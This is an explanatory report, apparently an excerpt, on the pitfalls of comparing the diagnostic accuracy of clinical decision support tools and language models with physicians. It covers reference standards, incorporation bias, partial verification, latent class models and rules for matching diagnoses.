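# Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of clinical decision support tools with that of physicians

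## How diagnostic tools are tested against physicians

A diagnostic decision support tool is software that takes a patient's findings, such as age, symptoms, signs on examination and test results, and suggests one or more diagnoses. Researchers have compared such tools with physicians for more than fifty years. They usually give both the same cases and publish the percentage that each diagnosed correctly.

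Most tools return a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, often ranked by likelihood. Physicians also draw up such lists. Sudden chest pain might come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta or acid reflux, and the physician picks the next questions and tests to tell these apart. The main danger is leaving the correct diagnosis off the list. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when the physician had never considered the correct diagnosis. A tool's list is meant to remind physicians of conditions they might otherwise miss.

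### From findings to a list

Some tools calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often it produces a given finding. Suppose that of 100 patients with abdominal pain, 30 have appendicitis and 50 have unexplained pain, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then 24 patients with the sign have appendicitis and 10 have unexplained pain, so a patient with the sign is more likely to have appendicitis than unexplained pain, even though unexplained pain is more common overall. A program repeats this calculation for many findings and several diseases. Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds built one for sudden abdominal pain around 1970, with seven possible diagnoses.

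Other programs use weights that experts set by hand. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes one that covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each disease gained points for the patient's findings that it could explain, and lost points for those it could not explain and for expected findings that were absent. For alcoholic hepatitis, recent drinking added 10 points, and its known absence subtracted 15. If the leading disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program gave it as the diagnosis. Otherwise the program asked for more information, and when it had no more useful questions, it listed the candidates in order of score.

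INTERNIST-1 required users to enter findings in a special vocabulary. Isabel Pro, the commercial tool in the trial that Marcin and colleagues planned, accepts key symptoms as free text. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, can take in a whole case report. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system built around such a model. It retrieves two similar past cases, searches a database of medical abstracts up to 25 times, and writes a differential diagnosis with citations. Language models now outscore physicians on many case sets. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 did so, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes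 a Microsoft tool that did the same.

### The two-by-two table

Medicine had a standard way to measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test before anyone tried to evaluate these tools. It suits a test for one disease that gives a positive or negative result. Investigators apply the test to a group of patients and then use another method, called the reference standard, to establish who has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It reserves the older term "gold standard" for methods free of error, which are rare.

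De Dombal's trial of the Leeds program supplies real numbers. Of its 304 patients, 85 turned out to have appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, for which the doctors found no cause needing surgery. The reference standard was usually what surgeons found when they operated. For patients who recovered without an operation, it was the absence of any cause at later review. Taking those two groups alone and treating the program as a test for appendicitis gives this table:

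| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Program put appendicitis first | 84 | 6 |
| Program did not put appendicitis first | 1 | 143 |
| Total | 85 | 149 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition whom the test marks as positive, here 84 out of 85, or 99%. Specificity is the proportion of people without the condition whom the test marks as negative, here 143 out of 149, or 96%. The most senior clinician to see each patient had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82% on the same two groups. Both measures matter because a program that diagnosed appendicitis in every patient with abdominal pain would have perfect sensitivity but lead to unnecessary surgery. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that neither measure is a fixed property of a test. Both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

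### Why a ranked list does not fit the table

The table requires a yes-or-no question and a group of patients for whom the answer is no. A general diagnostic tool chooses from hundreds or thousands of diseases, and in a typical test every patient has one of those diseases, so there is no disease-free group in which to count false alarms.

A list of possible diagnoses can be made to fit a two-by-two table by treating each case as a series of yes-or-no questions, one per disease, but specificity is then almost the same whether or not the list includes the correct diagnosis. For example, a tool might cover 1,000 diseases and list 20 of them for a patient who has exactly one. If the right disease is on the list, the other 19 entries are false positives, and the tool has correctly left out 980 of the 999 diseases the patient does not have, for a specificity of 98.1%. If the right disease is missing,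 all 20 entries are false positives and specificity is 979 out of 999, or 98.0%. The table also does not record rank, so a correct diagnosis counts the same in first place as in twentieth.

*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) describes the accuracy reported in studies of these tools as the proportion of searches in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of variable length. The paper calls this "accurate diagnosis retrieval" to distinguish it from the accuracy of an ordinary test. The measure resembles sensitivity averaged over the diseases in the case set, but no accompanying figure accounts for the wrong suggestions.

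### One comparison, step by step

Researchers can compare a diagnostic tool with physicians by enrolling patients as they arrive at a hospital. More often they use vignettes, written case descriptions used in place of real patients, because any number of physicians can then diagnose the same case.

Researchers often take hard cases from the clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching exercise that Richard Cabot introduced at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1923 and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), which tested a language model on 302 of these cases, describes the format. An expert physician receives the history and preliminary test results, offers a differential and a final diagnosis, and explains the reasoning. The published case ends with a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology.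 The patients are real, but Buckley and colleagues warn that the cases are highly curated and lean towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. The choice of source therefore also determines the case mix, meaning the proportions of diseases, severities and levels of difficulty among the cases.

The team then needs a reference standard for the correct diagnosis in every case. This might be a biopsy, the diagnosis in the hospital's discharge letter, or the agreed opinion of the experts who wrote the vignette.

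The tool and the physicians then diagnose each case. Someone enters the case into the tool and chooses which findings to include. The researchers decide how many diagnoses each side may suggest and which diseases are possible answers (the disease list). They also recruit the physicians, who may be students, general practitioners or specialists in the disease being studied, and decide whether to let them look things up.

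Graders use a matching rule to decide whether a suggested diagnosis counts as the same as the reference diagnosis. For example, they must decide whether a tool's answer of "hepatitis" matches a reference diagnosis of "acute viral hepatitis".

An accuracy index is a single number that sums up how often a tool or a physician is right. If the tool gets 62 of 100 cases right and the physicians get 50, their indexes are 62 and 50. The 62 is the tool's standalone accuracy, measured with no physician involved. The physicians' assisted accuracy is how often they are right when they can see the tool's output, and researchers would need a separate experiment to measure it.

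The same output can give very different accuracy figures depending on the team's decisions, which a result such as "62% against 50%" doesn't show. Buckley and colleagues ran CaBot on 72 referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research study of patients whose illnesses remained unexplained after earlier investigation. CaBot named the correct broad category of disease in 69% of cases and the specific disease or gene in 64%, and it listed the correct diagnosis first in 49%. Buckley and colleagues could have reported any of the three as the main result. For 46 of the 72 patients, the diagnosis counted as correct was one that the network had suggested after reviewing the records, and only the other 26 had reached a diagnosis through the network's full evaluation.

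### Early trials and what they found

In 1971, De Dombal's group tested the Leeds program on patients admitted to one surgical unit as emergencies with sudden abdominal pain. Hasman, in a later commentary on the trial, notes that the group chose this complaint because it is common, has few usual causes, and can often be diagnosed conclusively by an operation. The program used the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, recorded on first seeing the patient. The clinical team did not see the program's output.

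The disease the program rated most probable matched the final diagnosis in 279 of 304 patients (91.8%). The most senior clinician on each case was right in 242 (79.6%). Registrars were right 77.0% of the time, and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, were right in 72.2% of the cases for which they had recorded a diagnosis. If anything, the comparison favored the senior clinicians, since they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

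De Dombal and colleagues counted as failures eight patients whose conditions were outside the program's seven possible answers, and two more for whom the clinicians could not agree on the findings to enter. Without these ten patients, the program would have scored 279 out of 294 (94.9%). The group reported this figure but called it unrealistic, because no hospital can be sure that its next patient will have one of the seven conditions.

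In a much larger test, clinicians were more accurate than a diagnostic program. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) compared clinicians with a program for the same complaint, also based on Bayes' rule, in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The percentages don't explain why clinicians were less accurate than the program in Leeds but more accurate than the one in Scotland. The hospitals and patients differed, and perhaps so did how carefully staff recorded findings. Sutton's review earlier that year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), had accused studies in the field of poor design, bias and selective reporting.

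INTERNIST-1 had the harder task of diagnosing diseases across all of internal medicine. Miller and colleagues took the first 42 CPC cases of 1969 and kept the 19 in which the program's knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. They reasoned that the other cases would not be a fair test because the program could not name a disease missing from its knowledge base. Many of the patients had several diseases at once, so the 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses. The researchers compared the program's diagnoses with those of the hospital clinicians who had cared for the patients and the experts who had discussed the cases at the conference.

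| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, at the top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses, stated as definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |

When both definite and tentative correct answers are counted, the program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. With only definite answers, the figures drop to 40%, 53% and 67%. The discussants found the most diseases but also made the largest number of confident mistakes, which these percentages don't show. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use and said that, whatever the results, CPC cases should not be used to validate a program for the clinic.

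By 2015 there were enough such studies for Riches and colleagues to pool. They gathered 36 articles on 11 tools and combined the retrieval rates from 38 samples. The average was 70% (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%), but individual rates ranged from 25% to 98%. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies comes from something other than sampling error, was 97%. The tools differed, the cases ranged from simple to complex, and the average list ran from 13 diagnoses in one study of Isabel to more than 48 in a study of an older program called QMR. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular tool will perform in a particular clinic.

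Only seven of the studies compared a tool with other diagnosticians, who were doctors in six studies and students in one. The pooled results showed a small advantage for the tools that could easily have been due to chance. The studies also differed in how the correct diagnosis was determined. For real patients, Riches and colleagues accepted the diagnosis made in practice, such as the one at discharge, as a proxy for the truth. For written cases, they accepted the consensus of the experts who wrote them.

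## What counts as the true diagnosis

An accuracy figure measures how often diagnoses agree with the reference standard. If the standard is wrong about a patient, a correct diagnosis is counted as an error, and a diagnosis that makes the same mistake as the standard is counted as correct. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, describe an ideal standard as one that makes no errors, is the same for every patient, and is applied so soon before or after the test that the disease has no time to change.

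### The standards in use

Pathology comes closest to the ideal, but it can also be wrong. A biopsy needle can miss the tumor, and pathologists disagree about what they see. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study of breast pathology in which the measured accuracy of an AI system depended heavily on who was on the reference panel. A missed tumor usually affects the measured accuracy of physicians and tools about equally, because the miss has little to do with how either reasoned from the patient's history.

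Follow-up means waiting to see what happens to the patient, and the resulting diagnosis can differ from the pathology result even when nobody makes a mistake. Rutjes and colleagues give the example of an appendix that looks inflamed under the microscope but would have healed without surgery. Sending that patient home would count as an error under pathology but as correct under follow-up. Follow-up therefore favors whoever is slower to diagnose mild disease. Treatment can also cure an illness that nobody identified, and the patient's recovery then makes it seem that there was no illness.

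The discharge diagnosis is the hospital doctors' conclusion at the end of the stay. They have seen the test results, which gives them an advantage over anyone who diagnosed the patient on arrival, but a study that uses their diagnosis as the standard counts any mistake they make as correct. This favors physicians with similar training and habits, and it favors the treating team most if the study also scores that team's earlier diagnoses. Billing codes can introduce further errors, because someone translates the record into categories for payment. The codes omit some real conditions, so a tool that finds one of these gets no credit.

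With an expert panel, several physicians study each case, then vote or discuss it until they agree. If panel members share a mistaken belief, the comparison favors physicians who hold it too. Panel members can also disagree. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with a majority vote as a weighted coin toss. If 60% of experts give the majority answer on each case, a similar expert should match it about 60% of the time and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 cases. If 90% give the majority answer, the chance is 99%.

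Elangovan and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had set the standard. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on findings where the five were unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two. Guessing at random would score 50%. The split cases also masked differences between humans and machines. In spotting support devices, the radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points on the unanimous cases but trailed them by about 4 points on the split ones. (These are differences in F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right.) Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement.

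In an invented vignette, the true diagnosis is the one the writer intended, but the case may fit another disease equally well. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a primary care comparison in which reviewers checked every answer against a constructed reference with one designated primary diagnosis. Under such a rule, a defensible answer counts as wrong if the writer did not intend it. This favors physicians and tools that associate the disease with the same features as the writer does, so a tool would have an obvious advantage if its developers wrote the cases.

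The treating physician's own diagnosis is the easiest standard to obtain, since nearly every patient has one. A 2012 evaluation of the tool ML-DDSS, for example, used physicians' diagnoses as its gold standard. A study that uses this standard cannot show that a tool is more accurate than the physicians.

### Why agreement with physicians is not accuracy

Suppose the treating physicians are right in 85% of cases, a tool is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases. With many possible diseases, they will rarely make the same wrong diagnosis, so they agree in about 77% of cases. A study that took the physicians' diagnoses as the truth would therefore report 77% accuracy for a tool that is more accurate than they are. The same study would report 100% accuracy for a tool that copied the physicians, although that tool would be right in only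 85% of cases.

Hui and Walter (1980) noted in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that when investigators take a physician's diagnosis as correct, computer diagnosis appears to make more errors than it does.

Errors are seldom independent. An unusual presentation can mislead everyone, and a tool built from physicians' past diagnoses can repeat their mistakes. The next table keeps the treating physicians' accuracy at 85% and varies how much others share their errors.

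| Diagnostician | Actually right | Agrees with treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with independent errors | 90% | 77% |
| Tool that copies the physicians | 85% | 100% |
| Weaker tool that repeats all the physicians' errors and adds some of its own | 80% | 95% |
| Second group of physicians, who share two-thirds of the errors | 85% | 90% |

The weaker tool is right in 80% of cases and gives the physicians' own wrong answer in another 15%, so it agrees with them in 95% of cases, 18 points more than the best tool in the table. The last row matters most for a comparison with physicians. In 10% of cases, both groups of physicians make the same mistake. In the other 90%, each group is right about 94% of the time, independently of the other. The two groups therefore agree in 90% of all cases. A study would report an accuracy of 90% for physicians and 77% for the independent tool, when the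 true figures are 85% for physicians and 90% for the tool.

Agreement with the standard can differ from accuracy only in cases where the standard is wrong, so a standard with a 15% error rate can shift one score by at most 15 percentage points. It can shift the difference between two scores by up to 30 points, because the same error can lower the tool's score and raise the physicians'. If the standard is wrong in 1% of cases, these limits fall to 1 and 2 points, and a ten-point lead would still be a lead after the errors were corrected.

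One modest remedy is to rename the result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that grade clinical text, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity only when researchers have set the standard for comparison in advance and independently of the system under test, and reporting "percent agreement" otherwise.

### When the answer under test helps set the standard

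Incorporation bias arises when the diagnosis under test influences the reference diagnosis. Suppose a tool is right for 80 of 100 patients, the reference diagnoses come from discharge letters, and the hospital doctors can see the tool's suggestions. If they write 10 of its 20 wrong answers into the letters, the tool will be counted as right for 90 patients. De Dombal's group avoided this in Leeds by keeping their program's output from the clinical team.

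The bias can favor physicians too. If a study scores the admitting doctor's first impression against the same doctor's discharge diagnosis, any mistake the doctor never noticed counts as a correct diagnosis.

Rutjes and colleagues point out that if the test is informative, hiding its result from the panel may make the panel's diagnoses less accurate. They suggest asking the panel for a diagnosis without the result, then revealing the result and asking whether anyone wants to change their answer. Researchers can then score the tool against both sets of diagnoses, and the difference shows how much the tool influenced the standard it is scored against.

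### Patients without a firm diagnosis

Some reference standards are too dangerous or expensive to use on everyone. For example, doctors will not biopsy a patient who seems well. If researchers score only the patients who had a biopsy, this partial verification can greatly bias the measured accuracy.

If a tool looks for one disease in 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have it, and flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Suppose doctors then biopsy all 170 flagged patients but only a tenth of the other 830. That tenth includes 2 of the 20 patients whose disease the tool missed and 81 of the 810 it correctly cleared. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) and specificity 47% (81 of 171).

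If the doctors chose that tenth at random, counting each of those patients ten times recovers the true figures, but the weights are wrong if they chose patients who worried them for some other reason. Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that such corrections require knowing the pattern of missing data and cannot replace complete data. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) report in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that most studies drop missing and inconclusive results or handle them with simple methods that bias the estimates.

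Another approach is to use a second standard for patients who did not get the first. De Dombal's group, for example, relied on surgery for some patients and later review for others. Rutjes and colleagues cite evidence that studies with mixed standards report higher accuracy than studies that apply the preferred standard to everyone.

In tests of general diagnostic tools, researchers more often leave out patients who never received a firm diagnosis. These cases are probably harder for both physicians and tools. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have a firm diagnosis, and a tool is right for 80% of them but would be right for 40% of the other 30. Its published accuracy would be 80%, but its accuracy across all 100 would be 68%. The 40% has to be a guess, because nobody knows what those patients had. Researchers who include such patients have to accept a weaker standard for the true diagnosis, as Buckley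 and colleagues did when they counted the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's suggestions as correct.

### Ada in an emergency department

In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) tested Ada, an app that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests up to five conditions. In 2019, forty emergency patients at Rhode Island Hospital answered Ada's questions on a tablet before a doctor examined them. The researchers used the patients' discharge diagnoses as the standard. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw Ada's suggestions, so the suggestions could not influence those diagnoses.

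Three emergency physicians later read the patients' answers to Ada and suggested up to three diagnoses each. They did not know the discharge diagnoses and had not met the patients.

Seven of the 40 cases had incomplete data. Only 22 of the remaining 33 patients received a clear diagnosis. The other 11 had a symptom recorded as their final diagnosis: chest pain for six, back pain for two, abdominal pain for two and dizziness for one. Fraser and colleagues kept the chest pain and back pain cases and dropped the other three, which left 30 cases.

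| Matched at least one discharge diagnosis | First suggestion | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 63% | 70% |
| Three physicians, average | 47% | 69% | not asked |

The study's abstract describes Ada's 70% as close to the physicians' 69%. With three suggestions each, the physicians were ahead by 69% to 63%, a gap of fewer than two patients. The 95% confidence interval for Ada's 70% is 54% to 86%, so the study could not have detected a fairly large difference.

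The standard was also lenient in places. Discharge records listed an average of 2.5 diagnoses per patient, and matching any one of them was enough. Ada's first three suggestions included 41% of all listed diagnoses, and the physicians' answers included 46%. If the hospital had tested a patient for a heart attack, "heart attack" counted as correct even when the test was negative. This may be a reasonable way to measure judgment in an emergency, since doctors had thought the disease worth ruling out, but it wasn't the patient's diagnosis. The rule helped both physicians and software when they gave cautious answers.

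One of the three reviewing physicians also gave an expert opinion on unclear discharge diagnoses, more than six months after reviewing the cases. This could have introduced incorporation bias in the physicians' favor, though the long gap probably reduced it. The physicians also had a larger disadvantage, because they could not question or examine the patients. In 8 of the 30 cases, neither they nor Ada found a discharge diagnosis, which Fraser and colleagues attribute partly to the examinations and tests that only the hospital's doctors had. They describe defining the "correct diagnosis" as the greatest challenge in the study design.

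### Billing codes and the missing 8,482 diagnoses

The Ada study dropped three patients because they had no usable diagnosis. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) tested language models on the records of 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. The reference diagnoses were the 14,403 billing codes for these admissions, about 14 per patient, and the study dropped more than half of them.

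Some codes had to be excluded from the score. The records contained no medical history, physical examination or electrocardiogram, and a model has little chance of finding an irregular heartbeat without an electrocardiogram. Other codes, such as homelessness, are not diagnoses. Sarvari and Al-fagih used a second language model as a judge. For each code missing from the first model's answer, the judge decided whether the first model could have inferred it from the record. If the judge decided it could not, the code did not count toward the score.

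Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked first with a "hit rate" of 97.4%, or 5,767 of the 5,921 codes that remained after 8,482 were excluded. Its hits make up 40% of all 14,403 codes, but that figure is too low, since it counts as misses things that were not in the record. The 97.4%, however, depends on the judge being right each time it excluded a code the model had missed.

The order of the two questions makes this worse. The second question was asked only about codes that a model had missed, so only those codes could be dropped. The number of codes that counted therefore differed between models, even though all the models were tested on the same patients and, in the results below, scored by the same judge.

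| Model | Codes found | Codes counted | Hit rate | Found, as share of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,767 | 5,921 | 97.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5,061 | 5,317 | 95.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,113 | 5,472 | 93.4% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 4,630 | 5,045 | 91.8% | 32.1% |

Llama 4 Scout found 52 more codes than Claude 4 Opus but scored lower, because the judge left more of Claude's misses out of the score. If o4-mini had been scored on the same 5,921 codes as Gemini, the 4,630 codes it found would have given it 78%, not 92%. Sarvari and Al-fagih expected the models' relative ranking to stay the same on more complete records, but the order of Claude and Llama, at least, depends on how missed codes are counted.

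The choice of judge also affected the scores. GPT-4.1 scored 99.8% on 7,246 codes when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 96.8% on 5,575 codes when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Sarvari and Al-fagih considered GPT-4 Turbo too lenient. For instance, it accepted a code for long-term insulin use because the answer mentioned poorly controlled diabetes. No clinician checked the grades in this study. In a better design, physicians would mark which codes the record supports before any model answers, so that every model is graded against the same list.

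The 97.4% figure is not comparable with any physician's accuracy. The study included no physicians, and according to the paper, a true comparison with doctors would be very difficult without a hospital pilot. The study also did not count wrong suggestions, because a condition missing from a bill may still be real.

### Correcting or rebuilding the standard

*A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2009) sorts the methods for handling a missing or imperfect reference standard into four groups. Researchers can adjust for patients whose diagnoses were not verified, correct the accuracy estimate for known errors in the standard, build a better standard from several sources, or stop measuring accuracy and check whether the test's results predict outcomes that matter, such as later illness or response to treatment.

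Correcting for known errors is simple in the earlier example. If the physicians are right in 85% of cases and errors are independent, dividing the tool's 76.5% agreement by 0.85 gives its true accuracy, 90%. For the tool that copies the physicians, the same division gives an impossible 118%, which shows that the errors are not independent. A smaller overlap in errors would produce a wrong but believable answer. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two established corrections for yes-or-no tests, both of which require the standard's sensitivity and specificity. Those figures are rarely available for physicians' diagnoses across all of medicine.

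Some researchers recheck only the cases where the test and the standard disagree, using a further test or reviewer. This practice, called discrepant analysis, misses errors that the test and the standard share. The copying tool never disagrees with the physicians, so nobody reviews any of its cases and its score stays at 100%. Rutjes and colleagues advise against the method unless the second check is perfect and researchers also apply it to a random sample of the agreements.

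A composite standard uses a fixed rule to combine the results of several tests, excluding the one under study. Rutjes and colleagues show how the choice of standard can change a test's measured sensitivity, using 324 specimens that laboratories had tested for chlamydia. One rapid test had a sensitivity of 87% when judged against culture alone. The same test results gave a sensitivity of 83% when judged against a composite standard that counted a patient as infected if either culture or a DNA test was positive.

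### Blinded panels and follow-up

A panel is often the only option for conditions that no single test can diagnose conclusively. Rutjes and colleagues describe a study of heart failure in 405 older patients with chronic lung disease. Two cardiologists, a lung specialist and a general practitioner decided each case using all the available information except the blood test that was the main focus of the study. When the panel later reassessed a sample of the same patients without seeing its original decisions, it almost always reached the same conclusion (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

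*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels. Three-quarters of the panels had three or fewer members. Only 31% of the studies withheld the result of the test being evaluated from the panel, and 21% checked whether the panel's decisions were reproducible. In 83%, the published report omitted at least one critical detail about the method.

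Blinding prevents the tool from influencing the panel, but panel members can still make the same mistakes as the physicians in the comparison, and blinding doesn't settle which diagnosis is right when experts disagree. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure accuracy without relying on a single right answer. Seven physicians each gave three diagnoses for each of 360 medical dialogues, and the researchers divided the tool's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means that the tool agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other, on average. The best language models scored 1 or higher.

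The ratio shows expert disagreement, which a single accuracy figure does not. But it still measures agreement, so a tool scores higher when it repeats errors the experts share. Kopanichuk and colleagues also offer an "optimistic" version, which divides the tool's highest agreement with any expert by the lowest agreement between any two experts. With seven experts, the divisor is the lowest agreement among 21 pairs, which is an easy standard to meet.

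Follow-up has the advantage that neither the tool nor a panel decides the outcome. It works best for diseases that become obvious if doctors miss them. Rutjes and colleagues mention research on patients at low risk of a clot in the lung who had a negative blood test. Investigators withheld further testing and counted how many developed clots within three months. Researchers could use the same approach to count the serious illnesses that a tool failed to suggest. Follow-up would be much less useful for deciding which of two minor infections a patient had, because the patient would recover from either one.

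### Latent class models

Latent class models estimate accuracy without treating any diagnosis as the truth. They assume that each patient either has the disease or does not, and use the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests to work out how often each test errs.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population yields a two-by-two table of results, which contains three independent numbers once its total is fixed. The two tables therefore provide six numbers, which can determine the six unknowns: the share of people with the disease in each population, and the false positive and false negative rates of each test.

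One study applied the model to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 sanatorium patients with tuberculosis proven by culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates.

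*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) sets out the method's assumptions. There must be two or more populations, each test must be equally accurate in all of them, and the tests' errors must be independent among people with the same true disease status. Equal accuracy is doubtful because sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests.

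When a tool is compared with physicians, the assumption most likely to fail is that their errors are independent. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, two physicians are each right 85% of the time and a tool is right 90% of the time, and each of the three produces as many false positives as false negatives. If their errors are independent, the physicians agree with each other in 74.5% of cases and each agrees with the tool in 78%. For each diagnostician, let c be twice the accuracy minus one. Independence implies that twice the agreement rate of any pair, minus one, equals the product of their two values of c. The three pairs therefore give three equations, and solving them for c gives the correct accuracies of 85% for each physician and 90% for the tool.

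If the physicians share two-thirds of their errors, as in the earlier table, their agreement with each other rises to 91%, while their agreement with the tool stays at 78%. The same calculation then gives 95% for the physicians and 81% for the tool, which reverses the true order. With three yes-or-no tests, the model has as many unknowns as independent numbers, so it fits these data perfectly and the fit does not reveal the error. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examined how such dependent errors affect the estimates.

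More elaborate models allow for related errors, but they need more tests or outside information, and researchers must choose how to model the relationship. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, say that independence is rarely if ever thought valid in clinical practice. In their simulations, the model that assumed independence did badly with most kinds of related errors. A popular alternative with a restricted pattern of correlations sometimes did even worse, and a more flexible model did best overall. With real patients, a good fit does not show that a model is right. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, cite studies in which models with different assumptions about related errors all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and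 specificities.

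## When a suggestion counts as a match

Even when a patient's true diagnosis is certain, someone has to decide which answers match it. Suppose the reference diagnosis is "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", an infection of the heart's inner lining or valves by a common bacterium, and a tool suggests "bacterial endocarditis". The suggestion names the right disease but not the bacterium, so doctors could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct.

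Studies differ in which other answers they accept for the same patient. "Staph endocarditis" is a synonym, and "heart infection" is a broader term. "Streptococcal endocarditis" has the right organ but the wrong cause. If the patient also has diabetes, "type 2 diabetes" is a correct diagnosis but does not explain the fever.

### Comparing codes and spellings

One simple rule is to convert both diagnoses to codes and require the codes to match. Most studies that do this use ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. "Bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" have the same main code, I33.0, so they match. But streptococcal endocarditis also has that code, because ICD-10 records the bacterium in a separate code. A study that compares only main codes would therefore count a diagnosis that names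 the wrong bacterium as a match.

Codes also vary in how specific they are. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) counts a code more specific than the reference as an exact match. For example, E78.1, a particular disorder of blood fats, matches E78, the group of such disorders. A tool can therefore score an exact match even if the detail it adds is wrong. The paper also reports approximate matches, which include accepted alternative diagnoses, codes that share their top levels with a true diagnosis, and phrases that a program rates as close in meaning.

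Another approach is to compare spelling. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* The scoring program first checked whether the model's answer appeared inside the reference diagnosis. If not, it compared the two word by word and counted a similarity of at least 0.8 as a match. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both words.

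"Bacterial endocarditis" does not appear as a phrase in the longer reference, so the result depends on the individual words. "Endocarditis" has an exact match there, but "bacterial" has none. Requiring only one matching word would therefore accept "bacterial endocarditis" but also "fungal endocarditis", while requiring every word to match would reject "bacterial endocarditis".

Diagnoses with similar spellings can also be very different medically. "Hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid) has 14 characters and "hyperthyroidism" (an overactive one) has 15. They share 13, for a similarity of 0.90, so the program would count one as a match for the other. "Sarcoid" and "sarcoidosis" mean the same thing but score 0.78 by the same formula, although Gupta and colleagues give 0.89 for this pair. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss equivalent diagnoses with different wording,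 but it can also accept wrong ones. The models' real accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than reported, including the 39% reported for the best model.

### Graded scales

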